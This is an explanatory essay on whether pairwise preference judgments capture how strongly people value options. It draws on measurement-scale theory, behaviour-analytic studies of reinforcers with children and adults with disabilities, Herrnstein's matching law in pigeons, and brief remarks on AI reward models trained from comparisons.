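# Whether pairwise preference judgments measure how strongly people value outcomes in absolute terms

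## What a comparison records and what absolute strength means

A pairwise judgment is a statement or choice that expresses a preference between two options. For example, a diner picks soup over salad, a patient picks one treatment over another, or a reader decides which of two summaries is better. Psychologists, economists and AI developers collect many such judgments, partly because people give them easily, and use them to draw conclusions about how much people value the options. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference evaluates one item relative to another, whereas a word such as "good" evaluates an item by itself. Absolute strength, like "good", applies to an option by itself. It means how much someone values the option by a standard that does not depend on the alternative.

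Suppose Nora and Felix both rank coffee above tea and tea above water, but Nora loves all three drinks while Felix barely tolerates any of them. They give the same answer for every pair, and would keep doing so if asked a hundred times. An observer who has only these answers cannot tell the two apart, though someone who spent a day with them could.

### Four things the answers leave out

Whether coffee is good for Felix depends on his zero point, the level at which an option is neither good nor bad for him, or no better than getting nothing. He could rank the three drinks the same way if all were good, all were bad, or some were good and others bad. The same problem arises in AI systems that write several answers to a request and deliver the one with the highest score. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that scores learned from pairwise judgments rank the answers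 without showing whether any of them is acceptable, so the system may deliver an answer that is better than the others but still bad.

In 1919 the philosopher Brogan proposed defining "good" through a comparison, calling a thing good if it is better than its negation. Coffee is then good for Felix if he prefers having it to not having it. The proposal is sensible, but its result depends heavily on what not having the thing is like. If Felix is thirsty, going without is unpleasant, and he may prefer water to nothing while disliking both. Something can therefore be better than nothing without being good, so a study has to state whether its zero marks the threshold for "better than nothing" or for "good".

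A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a person prefers one option to the other. Nora might slightly prefer coffee to tea and strongly prefer tea to water, or the reverse. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, where the choices don't show which preference is stronger. The difference matters when there is risk. Suppose Nora can either have a cup of tea for certain or try a machine that usually makes coffee but sometimes produces warm water. She should take the tea if she only slightly prefers coffee to tea, but the machine may be worth the risk if she strongly prefers coffee, and her ranking is the same in both cases. The judgments used to train AI systems usually record only which option is preferred. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), fixing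 a dangerous flaw and polishing the wording each count as a single win.

Suppose that one cup of coffee is left. Both guests prefer it to tea, and a host who wants to do the most good would like to know which of them gains more from it. The host needs a unit that means the same for both. The economist Lionel Robbins denied in 1932 that anyone could have one: "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people." List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the remark as the orthodox view in economics. List also distinguishes comparisons of gains, as with the last cup, from comparisons of levels, such as whether Nora with water is at least as well off as Felix with coffee. A common unit alone would let the host compare gains but not levels.

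Finally, Nora and Felix may differ in what they would do for a cup of coffee. Nora may cross town for one while Felix stays in his chair. Effort and continued engagement are practical measures because an observer can count steps, minutes or button presses. But the counts also depend on how tired or busy the person is and how hard the task is. They show how much effort and engagement a person will sustain for an option under given conditions, and treating them as a measure of worth requires a further argument.

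Writers have used "absolute" for all of these, which invites confusion because the answer can depend on which sense is meant. Felix may detest water so much that he strongly prefers coffee to it but still finds coffee bad. Someone dependent on caffeine may queue for twenty minutes for a cup that only brings them back to feeling normal. Nora may think a third biscuit would be good but make no effort to get it. A claim that a method measures absolute value is therefore incomplete until its author specifies whether "absolute" refers to the zero point, the gap, the shared unit or the effort.

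### Three kinds of scale

Much of this question concerns what numbers can measure, which psychologists have long debated. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members could not agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes can be made to the numbers while preserving the information they carry.

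An ordinal scale records only order. The finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first, second and third, but not whether the winner won by an inch or a lap, or whether the runners were all fast or all slow. Any numbers that keep the order carry the same information, so the places could be numbered 1, 7 and 50 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

An interval scale represents the size of differences as well as order. On the Celsius scale, the usual example, the step from 20 to 30 degrees equals the step from 30 to 40, and the two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 68, 86 and 104. Ratios change in the conversion. The reading of 60 degrees Celsius is twice the reading of 30, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence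 of temperature. One can multiply all the numbers on an interval scale by a positive constant and add another constant without losing any information.

A ratio scale, such as weight, has a zero that means something. A ten-kilogram suitcase is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one, in pounds as well as in kilograms, and a weight of zero is no weight at all. Here the only harmless change is multiplication by a positive constant. (Stevens later gave the name "absolute" to a narrower class, ratio scales with a natural unit, such as the count of eggs in a box. Nobody expects to value coffee on one of those.)

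Economists and decision theorists apply this to preferences through the idea of utility. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. Utility once meant a quantity of pleasure, but in modern usage it need not. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water fit both Nora's and Felix's pairwise answers. The numbers 100, 99 and 2, which would put coffee and tea almost level, fit them equally well, as do −1, −50 and −51, which would make every drink bad. Utility based only on such answers is therefore ordinal.

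Suppose that some better method put utility on an interval scale. Write *u* for the original numbers and *v* = *au* + *b* for a rescaled set, where *a* is positive. Then

[*v*(coffee) − *v*(tea)] / [*v*(tea) − *v*(water)] = [*u*(coffee) − *u*(tea)] / [*u*(tea) − *u*(water)],

because *b* cancels in each difference and *a* cancels in the ratio. So if the numbers are 4, 2 and 1, the step from tea to coffee is twice the step from water to tea, and that fact is secure. The zero point is not. Subtract 5 from each number and the result is −1, −3 and −4, which is just as good a representation and has turned three pleasant drinks into three nasty ones. Nor is there a shared unit, since one may multiply Nora's numbers by a hundred and leave Felix's alone.

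List applies the same test to comparisons between people, counting a statement as meaningful only if it stays true under every harmless change. The results below for the zero point and for gains across people are his, and those for gaps within one person follow from the definitions of the scales.

| What the numbers carry | Zero point | Gaps within one person | Gains across people |
|---|---|---|---|
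| Order only | no | no | no |
| Order and a meaningful zero | yes | no | no |
| Interval scale, separate units | no | yes | no |
| Interval scale, common unit | no | yes | yes |
| Ratio scale, separate units | yes | yes | no |
| Ratio scale, common unit | yes | yes | yes |

We can know that Felix likes coffee and dislikes tea without knowing how strongly he prefers coffee, and we can know how strongly he prefers each option to every other without knowing whether he likes any of them. So showing that a method measures one of these quantities does not show that it measures the others. The word "cardinal" obscures the difference because people use it for both interval and ratio scales.

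Stevens's reason for thinking that psychologists could mostly ignore the zero point does not apply to value. He observed that the traits they measure usually exist in a positive amount that is large compared with the variation between people, and nobody needs to define zero intelligence to give an intelligence test. But people regularly face options whose values fall on both sides of zero, and whether they should accept an option often depends on which side it lies on.

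The table has no column for effort because effort is a fact about behaviour, and no choice of utility scale can determine it. One can still ask whether utility predicts effort.

### Reinforcers, schedules and reward models

Two research traditions outside economics supply much of the evidence, and each has its own vocabulary.

Behaviour analysts study how the consequences of an action affect whether a person or animal repeats it. A reinforcer is a consequence that increases or maintains the behaviour that produces it. If Felix presses a button more often once it delivers coffee, coffee is a reinforcer for him, whether or not he says he likes the taste. A single schedule offers one response with one reinforcer, such as a button that gives tea. A concurrent schedule offers two or more responses at once, each with its own reinforcer, such as one button for tea and another for coffee. The subject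 makes a pairwise judgment by pressing one button rather than the other.

Roscoe, Iwata and Kahng (1999), in *Relative versus Absolute Reinforcement Effects*, found that items people seldom chose could still sustain responding when offered alone. They called what the concurrent arrangement measures "relative" and what the single arrangement measures "absolute". These terms are still used, though their meaning has shifted somewhat. Newman, Roscoe and Schaefer (2026), in *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, test the "absolute" effect of a less preferred item by offering it alongside a second option that produces nothing. Strictly, this is still a comparison, but its baseline is fixed because the second option always produces nothing, rather than something the person might like more.

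In AI development the central instrument is the reward model, which is trained to score AI outputs, often so that outputs people preferred receive higher scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical training record as a prompt (the request given to the system), the response a person preferred and the response the person rejected. Developers adjust the model until it tends to score the preferred response above the other, and nobody has to supply a correct score for either. Developers then use the scores to choose among answers or to train the system that writes them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that what this field calls a reward function is what others call a utility function, so the earlier point about scales applies here too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model trained on comparisons is no "absolute measurement device", and that its zero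 is arbitrary for each prompt. If a poem scores 2 and a recipe written for a different prompt scores 1, the scores do not show that the poem is better or that either is good.

### Is there anything more to recover?

A sceptic may say that the missing quantities never existed. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the order if pairwise comparisons are our only access to rewards. One could similarly say that Nora's and Felix's rankings agree and that it is pointless to ask who "really" likes coffee more.

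List's paper distinguishes underdetermination from indeterminacy. Evidence underdetermines a claim when it is consistent with both the claim and a rival. The claim is indeterminate when there is also no independent fact about which one is right. The drink rankings underdetermine the zero point, the gaps and the unit. Indeterminacy is a much stronger claim, and the rankings cannot establish it, because the missing information may be due to the question people were asked. For some of these quantities, it clearly is. Nora crosses town for coffee and Felix does not, and that difference is as observable as any choice between two cups.

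A unit shared between people is hard to establish. List argues that even the strongest behavioural evidence leaves it underdetermined. He still thinks people can compare utilities in a principled way if they add to the evidence either a judgment that certain states of affairs have special moral significance or a fixed link between utility and some observable sign of it. For instance, one might count equal distances walked as equal gains. That would give an answer about the last cup of coffee, but the answer would be only as well justified as the assumption about walking.

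There are three possible ways to measure each of these quantities. Comparisons alone may be enough if they are of the right kind. For example, choices among gambles can reveal the relative size of gaps when a person treats risk consistently. Comparisons may also be enough only with an added assumption, such as one about how people make errors or what two people have in common. Or it may take another kind of measurement, such as offering Felix coffee with no alternative and counting how often he comes back. The question is which method works for each quantity: the zero point, the size of the gap, a unit shared between people, and the effort that an option will sustain.

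## Choosing an item and working for it

Effort is the easiest of these quantities to observe, and behaviour analysts have measured it alongside choice for four decades. Many of the people they teach have severe developmental disabilities and speak little or not at all. A teacher who wants to reward such a child for learning a new skill needs to know what the child will work for, but often cannot ask the child. Asking caregivers helps only a little. In *Integrating Caregiver Report With a Systematic Choice Assessment to Enhance Reinforcer Identification* (Fisher, Piazza and colleagues, 1996), six caregivers ranked 16 standard items by how much they expected their child to like them, and the children then chose among the items. The two orders correlated at only 0.19, and at only 0.32 for items that the caregivers had suggested themselves.

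Behaviour analysts therefore test the person directly, using either a preference test or a reinforcer test. A preference test records which items the person approaches or picks, and can cover many items in an hour. A reinforcer test takes longer. As Heckert (2018) explains in *Preference for Food and Non-food Items of Known Reinforcing Values*, the tester first counts how often the person makes some response, such as pressing a switch, when it earns nothing. The response then earns the item for a while, then nothing, then the item again. If responding rises, falls and rises with these phases, the item is a reinforcer. Absolute strength here means how much the person responds for an item when they can earn nothing better.

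### Three ways to rank items

In 1985 Pace and colleagues published a test that presents 16 items one at a time. They counted how often the person reached for each item, smiled at it, handled it or consumed it. They then tested the items that the person approached on more than 80% of trials, and those tended to work as reinforcers. But some people approach nearly everything, which leaves many items tied for first place. Fisher, Piazza and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of Two Approaches for Identifying Reinforcers*, addressed this with the paired-stimulus test, which offers two items at once and gives the person only the one they approach first. In a third method, the person picks one item from an array, the tester removes it, and the person picks again from the rest. This takes fewer trials than testing pairs, but the person has to attend to more items at a time.

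In the paired-stimulus test that Fisher and colleagues used in 1996, the therapist paired each of 16 items with every other item once, in random order, for a total of 120 trials. The standard items included a mirror, juice, an ice pack, coffee grounds to smell and a hug from the therapist. On each trial the therapist placed two items 0.7 metres apart, about the same distance in front of the child, and waited five seconds. If the child reached for, pointed at or looked at an item, the child received it for five seconds while the therapist removed the other. The therapist blocked any attempt to take both. If the child did nothing, the therapist let the child sample each item and offered the pair for another five seconds, then moved on if there was still no response. An item's score is the percentage of its 15 trials on which the child chose it, and the scores give the ranking.

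If a child makes a choice on every trial, the average score for any set of 16 items is 50%. The child makes 120 choices, so each item wins an average of 7.5 of its 15 trials. The average would be the same for sixteen favourite toys as for sixteen pieces of cardboard, and one item can gain a win only if another loses one. Only the trials on which the child takes neither item provide information about how appealing the set is as a whole.

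### Low-ranked items that people work for

Roscoe and colleagues ran both the single-item test and the paired test with eight people with intellectual disabilities, and used the disagreement between the tests to select a high-preference and a low-preference item for each person. The person had selected the high-preference item on at least 75% of trials in both tests. The person had selected the low-preference item on every trial when it came alone, but on no more than 25% of trials when it came in a pair.

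The researchers then had the participants work for the items. When a concurrent schedule offered both items and every response earned one, seven of the eight people consistently favoured the high-preference item. When a single schedule offered only the low-preference item, six of those seven responded as fast for it as they had for the high-preference item under the concurrent schedule. For the seventh, the low-preference item had no reinforcing effect.

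Those six people made only a small share of their responses for the low-preference item because a better item was available at the same time, and time spent earning one could not be spent earning the other. Someone who saw only the results from the concurrent schedule could have concluded that the low-preference item was useless as a reward.

This result does not show that the two items were equally valuable. Every response earned an item immediately, so people had little reason to slow down for either one. Penrod, Wallace and Dyer (2008), in *Assessing Potency of High- and Low-Preference Reinforcers*, observed that such results came from schedules that required very little work, which left open what would happen if each item required more. The selection rule also made this finding more likely, because each low-preference item was one that the person had never refused when it was offered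 alone. The result therefore provides little evidence about items that people refuse even when offered nothing else.

Newman and colleagues found the same pattern with two teenagers with autism, using social interactions as rewards. In a paired-stimulus test, Marley, who was 17, chose head rubs on 92% of trials and eye contact on 22%. Alex, who was 14, chose a game of "copy me" on 93% and comments about his schedule on 32%. Each teenager then earned these interactions by touching coloured cards, while touching another card produced no reward. The researchers ran each arrangement twice.

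| Touches per minute | Top-ranked interaction, both available | Low-ranked interaction, both available | Low-ranked interaction, top-ranked one absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marley | 13.1, then 18.5 | 0, then 0 | 5.9, then 7.4 |
| Alex | 7.7, then 15.6 | 0.5, then 0.7 | 16.8, then 20 |

Marley never touched the card for eye contact while he could earn head rubs. When head rubs were unavailable, he touched it six or seven times a minute, still well below his rate for head rubs. When the game was unavailable, Alex worked at least as fast for the schedule comments as he ever had for the game. Their choice data were nearly identical, but only Alex worked as fast for his lower-ranked reward as for his higher-ranked one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers never offered Alex the game with only the empty option beside it, and he might have worked faster for it then.

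The effect does not appear in everyone. In the first experiment of Francisco, Borrero and Sy (2008), in *Evaluation of Absolute and Relative Reinforcer Value Using Progressive-Ratio Schedules*, low-preference items worked as reinforcers on their own for two of three participants. Lee and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relation Between Reinforcer Efficacy and Preference*, reversed the usual procedure by measuring how well six foods worked as reinforcers before ranking them by choice. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly for one participant and partly for the other, and the disagreements tended to involve the weakest reinforcers. This makes it hard to use a preference ranking to decide which items are too weak to be useful, because the ranking is least reliable near that cut-off.

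These samples are very small. Repeating each condition within a person gives good evidence about that person, and Marley's behaviour changed every time the rewards did, but it gives much weaker evidence about how common the pattern is. Even if Roscoe and colleagues had drawn their participants at random, six out of seven would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The studies do establish that an item ranked low can still be a strong reinforcer, since a few clear cases are enough to show that.

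### Last in one set, first in another

An item may rank low only because the others in the set are good too. Graff and Larsen (2011), in *The Relation Between Obtained Preference Value and Reinforcer Potency*, began with items that people thought the participants, aged 12 to 18, would like. Paired-stimulus tests produced a clear ranking for each participant, but in later reinforcer tests, high-ranked and low-ranked items sustained similar rates of responding. The researchers then tested the last-ranked item against seven new ones, and it came first. In a second round of reinforcer tests, the top-ranked items worked as reinforcers and the low-ranked ones did not.

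This can happen without anyone's tastes changing. Suppose a girl likes crisps, grapes, raisins, string and a paper clip, in that order. Raisins would rank last in a test of the first three items and first in a test of the last three, even though her preference between any two items stayed the same. An item's rank depends on how many of the other items she prefers it to, and the tester chooses those items. This is how an item that worked as a reward could come last in Graff and Larsen's first test, while one that did not came last in their second. A tester who discards the bottom half of every ranking will discard good rewards if the whole set is good, and keep poor ones if the whole set is poor.

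An item's rank can also change while the set of items stays the same. An abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, a website for behaviour analysts, describes a comparison between the item ranked first in an initial preference test and the item ranked first immediately before a reinforcer test. The two were equally effective reinforcers.

### Snacks against toys

Food and leisure items provide the best-studied example of a changed set. In 1997 DeLeon, Iwata and Roscoe asked 14 people with intellectual disabilities to choose from an array of foods, then from an array of leisure items, and then from a set combining each person's top three of both. According to Heckert, a food ranked first for 12 of the 14, and for eight people all three foods outranked every leisure item. Behaviour analysts call this displacement. The researchers tested two people whose leisure items had dropped below the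 food, and the leisure items still worked as reinforcers for both.

Goldberg, Roscoe and colleagues (2023), in *Single- vs. Combined-Category Preference Assessments*, added social interaction to the categories tested and used paired-stimulus tests with five people with autism. Combining the categories produced displacement in three participants, and for two participants the items that ranked low in the combined test worked as reinforcers. Social interaction did not rank in the high-preference group for three participants, yet it reinforced responding in four. A teacher who relied on the ranking could have overlooked a free, readily available reward.

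Carter and Zonneveld (2020), in *A Comparison of Displacement and Reinforcer Potency for Typically Developing Children*, found that five of 15 children preferred food, three preferred leisure items and seven had no preference between the categories. They gave a work test to seven of the eight children with a preference. Four did more of the task that earned their top-ranked item, while three showed no measurable difference in work despite a clear preference in the ranking.

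A toy also has no natural serving size. In *The Effect of Magnitude on the Displacement of Leisure Items*, Miller, Snyder and colleagues (2025) worked with three children aged four and five, each of whom ranked three sweets above every toy. When the researchers lengthened access to the toy from 30 seconds to 90, two of the children, Abby and Joey, chose it on every trial. They went back to the sweet when the researchers cut access to 60 seconds, and returned to the toy at 90. The third child, Kyle, changed his choice only when the researchers also cut his quarter of a Starburst to a sixteenth. The researchers did not test whether longer access made the toys better reinforcers, so their finding concerns choice alone. But it shows how much a ranking of toys and sweets depends on portions that the tester chose arbitrarily, which in Abby's original ranking were 30 seconds with a Slinky and a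 small piece of sweet.

### Top-ranked items that fail

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and expect too much of the top-ranked item, since some item ranks first even in a poor set. The low-ranked items in Graff and Larsen's second set did not work as reinforcers. If a tester had offered only those items, one of them would probably have ranked first, but it would have been no better as a reinforcer.

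Nobody ran that test, however, and direct cases are scarce. In the closest one, *Current Limits to Reinforcer Identification for Some Persons With Profound Multiple Disabilities*, Ivancic and colleagues (1996) gave 15 people a preference test and then a task that was about as easy as the researchers could make it. Three people approached at least one item on 80% or more of trials and still showed no reinforcement effect. A high work requirement does not explain this failure. But approaching an item often is different from choosing it over other items in pairs, and the items may not have been the problem. Staff had identified some participants as having chronic training needs, and none of them showed a reinforcement effect. This group differed from the others in how much they moved and how quickly they responded. Someone may like an item very much and still find it hard to make the response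 that earns it.

The failure in Fisher and colleagues' 1996 study was shorter. The researchers took the top item from a paired-stimulus test of a standard set and the top item from a separate test of the caregivers' set, and placed each by a different chair. A child could have either item by sitting down. Alec, who was 11, clearly preferred the caregivers' item at first. After a period in which sitting earned nothing, the researchers brought both items back, but Alec rarely chose either until session 33, when he began to pick the caregivers' item consistently again. Since he returned to the same item, a weak set is an unlikely explanation. *We tried reinforcement, but it didn't work* (DeLeon, 2017) lists several other explanations for cases of this kind: the person may have had enough of the item for now, may get it free elsewhere, or may find the response too hard.

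The same experiment does show that the top-ranked item in one set can be worth more than the top-ranked item in another. All five children in this stage came to favour the top item from the caregivers' set over the top item from the standard set. It is unknown whether the standard item would have worked alone, because a better item was always available. The same arrangement hid the value of low-ranked items in the study by Roscoe and colleagues. Sets with few well-liked items do occur. Fisher and colleagues cite a 1991 study by Green and others in which half the participants had at most one high-preference item in a standard set of 12.

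There is more evidence that a low-ranked item in an appealing set can still motivate a person to work than that the top-ranked item in a dull set can fail to. The second can happen because a ranking always puts some item first, even if the person wants none of them, but researchers have seldom observed it. One likely reason is that they usually test items that caregivers expect the person to enjoy, so dull sets are rare. The problem may be more common in ordinary classrooms, where teachers use whatever is available, but that is a guess.

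As a precaution, a tester can record every trial on which the person takes neither item, although an instruction to "pick one", which both Newman and colleagues and Miller and colleagues gave, probably makes such trials less frequent. A tester can also include nothing as an option. Newman and colleagues put a blank card in their paired-stimulus test that led to no interaction, and neither teenager ever chose it. Marley's low score for eye contact therefore came from trials on which he chose other interactions, not the blank card. Even so, choosing eye contact over nothing takes a single touch, and only the later work test showed that he would keep touching a card to get it.

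### What choice detects

Despite these failures, rankings often predict what people will work for. *Applied Behavior Analysis and the Zoo*, a review of how zoos have borrowed these methods, cites four studies in which higher-ranked items were often the more effective reinforcers. These include the original work by Pace and colleagues and *Using a Choice Assessment to Predict Reinforcer Effectiveness* (Piazza, Fisher and colleagues, 1996), which sorted items into high, middle and low preference and compared how well they reinforced responding.

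Some of this support is not fully independent of the preference tests, because it comes from concurrent schedules, which also ask people to choose between items. Piazza and colleagues compared the items this way, as did Fisher and colleagues in 1992 when they found that the paired test predicted responding better than the single-item test. These studies show that one kind of choice predicts another, which is useful to a teacher who has several rewards available, but they do not show how much work each item would sustain alone.

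Newman and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to an independent test. They taught Marley and Alex to build Lego models in eight steps, with a different consequence for each model: the top-ranked interaction, the low-ranked one or none. The teenagers saw one model at a time, so they were not choosing between rewards. In all four comparisons, two for each teenager, they first mastered the model that earned the top-ranked interaction, so a ranking made from single touches of a photograph predicted which task they would learn first. The advantage was sometimes small. When Marley mastered that model in his second comparison, he could already do seven of the eight steps on the other two, including the one that earned no interaction. The researchers then switched all the models to the top-ranked reward, so it is unknown whether the low-ranked one would have been enough with more practice.

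When choice and an easy single task disagree about which item is better, there is also good reason to trust choice. Fisher and colleagues point to Herrnstein's work in the 1960s, which found that two schedules with very different rates of reward can produce similar response rates when each operates alone. When both operate at once, responses divide roughly in proportion to the reward. An easy task can also hit a ceiling. Each of Alex's touches earned three to five seconds of interaction, so if he waited for each interaction to end before touching the card again, he could not have made more than about 20 touches a minute. He reached 20 with the low-ranked reward, so a much better reward could hardly have produced a higher number.

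Disagreements between preference tests and work tests can be hard to interpret, as Heckert's own experiment shows. He measured how strongly food and non-food items reinforced responding in three people, then offered them the same items in a preference test. They tended to choose food when the two kinds of item had about equal reinforcing value, and chose the non-food items when those were much more reinforcing. The food may have been slightly more valuable to them, and the work test too coarse to detect the difference. Or people may favour food when choosing more than they do when working for it. Response rates on an easy task cannot separate these explanations, because if the first is right, such rates miss small differences in value.

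## Why the split between two options hides the total effort

Experiments on pigeons in the 1960s help explain why choice can reveal differences that response rates don't show. They also show that an animal can divide its responses between two options in the same proportion whether it responds a lot or very little, so the split doesn't measure total effort. Absolute strength here means the number of responses an option sustains in a given time. Later, the discussion turns to a rival standard, which is how well responding holds up under disruption.

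### How pigeons divide their pecks

On a variable-interval schedule, a timer makes a reward available after an unpredictable wait with a fixed average length, and the next response earns it. If the average is three minutes, a pigeon that pecks steadily gets about 20 rewards an hour. Pecking twice as fast earns it almost no extra rewards, because the timer limits how often they become available. An experimenter can therefore fix the reward rate for each option while letting the animal respond as much or as little as it likes.

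Herrnstein (1961), in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, gave three hungry pigeons a red key and a white key, each with its own variable-interval schedule. A reward was four seconds' access to grain. In one arrangement both keys paid every three minutes on average. In another, one paid every 1.8 minutes and the other every nine. Herrnstein chose each pair of schedules so that the two keys together paid 40 rewards an hour. After changing keys, a pigeon could earn nothing for 1.5 seconds, which discouraged it from simply alternating. The share of pecks that a key received was never more than about 8% away from its share of the rewards. Psychologists call this result the matching law:

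B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2),

where B1 and B2 are the response rates on the two keys and R1 and R2 are the rates of reward the animal obtains from them.

The pigeons made roughly 100 pecks for every reward, so they could have divided their pecks in almost any proportion and still collected the same food. Matching was not automatic. When Herrnstein removed the 1.5-second penalty, two pigeons that got about 66% of their rewards from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Later researchers added a sensitivity term to the law, and *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports a typical value of about 0.8 in animals, where 1 is perfect matching. At 0.8, an option that supplies 90% of the rewards attracts about 85% of the responses.

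Both versions of the law relate one ratio to another, so neither determines the total response rate. A pigeon that pecks 60 times a minute at one option and 40 at the other satisfies the equation as well as one that pecks 6 and 4 times.

Herrnstein at first proposed that the rate of pecking on each key is proportional to the rewards from that key alone. Matching would then result from two independent responses, each with its own absolute strength. He recognized a problem with this proposal, because response rates in earlier single-key experiments had levelled off as rewards increased. His own experiment could not show whether the proposal was right, because the two keys together always provided 40 rewards an hour. With that total fixed, the pecking rate on one key would rise in a straight line with its rewards even if it also depended on the rewards from the other key.

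Catania (1963), in *Concurrent performances*, found that a pigeon pecks one key less when the other delivers rewards more often. He described the response rate on key 1 as *K*R1/(R1 + R2)^(5/6), where *K* is a constant for each pigeon and R1 and R2 are the reward rates on the two keys. The response rates on the two keys add up to *K*(R1 + R2)^(1/6). If both keys delivered rewards ten times as often, the split would stay the same and total pecking would rise by only about 47%.

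### An equation for the total

Herrnstein proposed a more general account in *On the Law of Effect* (1970). It starts from the idea that an animal is always doing something. A pigeon that is not pecking a key may be preening, looking around or resting, and these activities have rewards of their own. Suppose that all its behaviour, measured in units of pecks, adds up to a constant *k*, and that matching holds across everything it does. Key 1's share of all behaviour, B1/*k*, then equals its share of all reward, which gives

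B1 = *k*R1/(R1 + R2 + Re).

B1, R1 and R2 are defined as before. The constant *k* is the rate at which the animal would respond if it did nothing else. Re is the reward it gets from everything other than the two keys, in the same units as R1 and R2. When only one key is available, Re is also the rate of reward at which responding reaches half of *k*, as *Characterizing operant hyperactivity in the Spontaneously Hypertensive Rat* points out.

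Suppose *k* is 100 responses a minute and Re is 5 rewards an hour. The table gives the results for three pairs of options, along with the response rate the weaker option would sustain if the stronger one were removed.

| Rewards per hour from the two options | Share of responses for the stronger | Total responses per minute | Responses for the weaker, both available | Responses for the weaker, alone |
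|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 95 | 38 | 89 |
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 67 | 27 | 44 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% | 17 | 7 | 7 |

Dividing one response rate by the sum of both cancels *k* and the denominator, so the split is 60:40 every time. An observer who knew only the split could not tell whether an animal pecks almost constantly or spends most of its time on something else.

Counting the responses recovers some of the missing information. If T is total responding, the equation gives (R1 + R2)/Re = T/(*k* − T), which is 20, 2 and 0.2 for the three rows. Someone who knows T and *k* can therefore work out how rewarding the two options are together, compared with everything else the animal could do, and then use the split to divide that amount between them. This requires a count of responses over time and an estimate of the animal's ceiling, *k*, neither of which can be obtained from the choices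 alone.

The first row also shows that a weak option can support nearly full responding on its own. The option that delivers 40 rewards an hour gets 38 responses a minute when the richer option is available and 89 when it isn't, while the richer option alone would get 92. Roscoe and colleagues found this pattern with low-ranked items. In the last row, removing the richer option makes almost no difference, because the background was already the main competitor. A weak option alone supports nearly full responding only if it delivers much more reward than the background does.

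### When every response pays

The equation describes interval schedules, but most of the tests with children and teenagers described earlier used the simplest ratio schedule instead, rewarding every response. On a ratio schedule, rewards depend on the number of responses, so working faster earns more.

On interval schedules it makes sense to try the poorer option now and then, because a reward may be waiting there. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* notes that researchers consistently observe matching on these schedules. On ratio schedules there is no reason to check. If one key gives a reward for every tenth peck and another for every twentieth, each peck on the second key is worth half as much, however long the pigeon has stayed away. Matching requires all the keys the pigeon uses to yield the same number of rewards per peck, so here it can match only by putting every peck on one key.

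A test that rewards every response with one of two unequal items should therefore produce all-or-none choice. Marley's choices between head rubs and eye contact followed this pattern. A score of 100 to 0 in such a test shows which option is better but not by how much, since a small advantage is enough to produce it. The matching law is also uninformative here because, as Herrnstein pointed out, the share of responses must equal the share of rewards when every response earns a reward. His equation suggests why low-ranked items do better when offered alone, but *k* and Re can't be estimated from these choice scores.

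### Why choice can be more sensitive

Pigeons' choices between two options reflect the size of a reward better than their response rates do. In another 1963 paper, Catania reported that a pigeon with one key pecked at about the same rate whether each reward gave it three seconds of food or six. When two keys were available, the rate on each key was proportional to the length of its reward. Neuringer (1967) compared the two measures within one experiment and found that pigeons' choices varied with the duration of the food, while their response rates changed comparatively little.

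Herrnstein's equation can account for this if a reward of twice the size counts as twice the reward. With the same values of *k* and Re, doubling the reward for a single option from 60 to 120 raises responding only from 92 to 96, because the animal was already near its ceiling. With two options at 60 each, doubling the reward for one raises its share of responses from 50% to 67%. The single-key rate is especially insensitive when Re is small, as it would be for a pigeon with little else to do in a bare chamber. *Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* cites two findings that support this explanation. Estimates of Re are much lower for pigeons than for rats, whose response rates depend more on reward, and pigeons responded more like rats when experimenters gave them another source of reward.

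Relative measures can therefore be better at detecting a difference in value, even though they cannot show how much either option is valued. But the two kinds of measure sometimes rank the options differently, so one is evidently not just a less sensitive version of the other. Wright and Reed (2024), in *Influence of amount and delay of reward on choice and response rate*, trained 18 rats on two levers that usually appeared one at a time, with occasional free choices between them. Six of the rats could get one pellet immediately from one lever and two, four or eight pellets from the other. When the larger reward was also immediate, they almost always chose it, yet they pressed faster for the single pellet when the levers appeared separately. Six other rats had to wait three seconds for the single pellet. When the larger reward took eight seconds, four of them came to prefer the single pellet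 in free choices, but all six still pressed faster for the larger reward.

### Whether a lone response is still a choice

If choice and response rate can disagree, there may be no absolute strength for them to measure. Herrnstein argued in 1970 that responding is always relative, writing in his abstract that "the absolute rate of any response is proportional to its associated relative reinforcement." On this view, a pigeon with one key is choosing between pecking and everything else it might do, although the experimenter records only the pecks. Premack (1959), in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*, had already argued that reinforcers are relative too, because whether one activity reinforces another depends on how often the animal engages in each.

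If Herrnstein is right, how much a person responds for an item offered alone still depends on other rewards, which the tester cannot see. McDowell (1982) explains that the same reward sustains more responding in an environment with few other rewards than in one with many. With *k* at 100, an option that pays 10 rewards an hour sustains 67 responses a minute when Re is 5, but only 20 when Re is 40. So if Nora presses a button for coffee more often than Felix does, she may like coffee more, or she may have fewer other rewards available.

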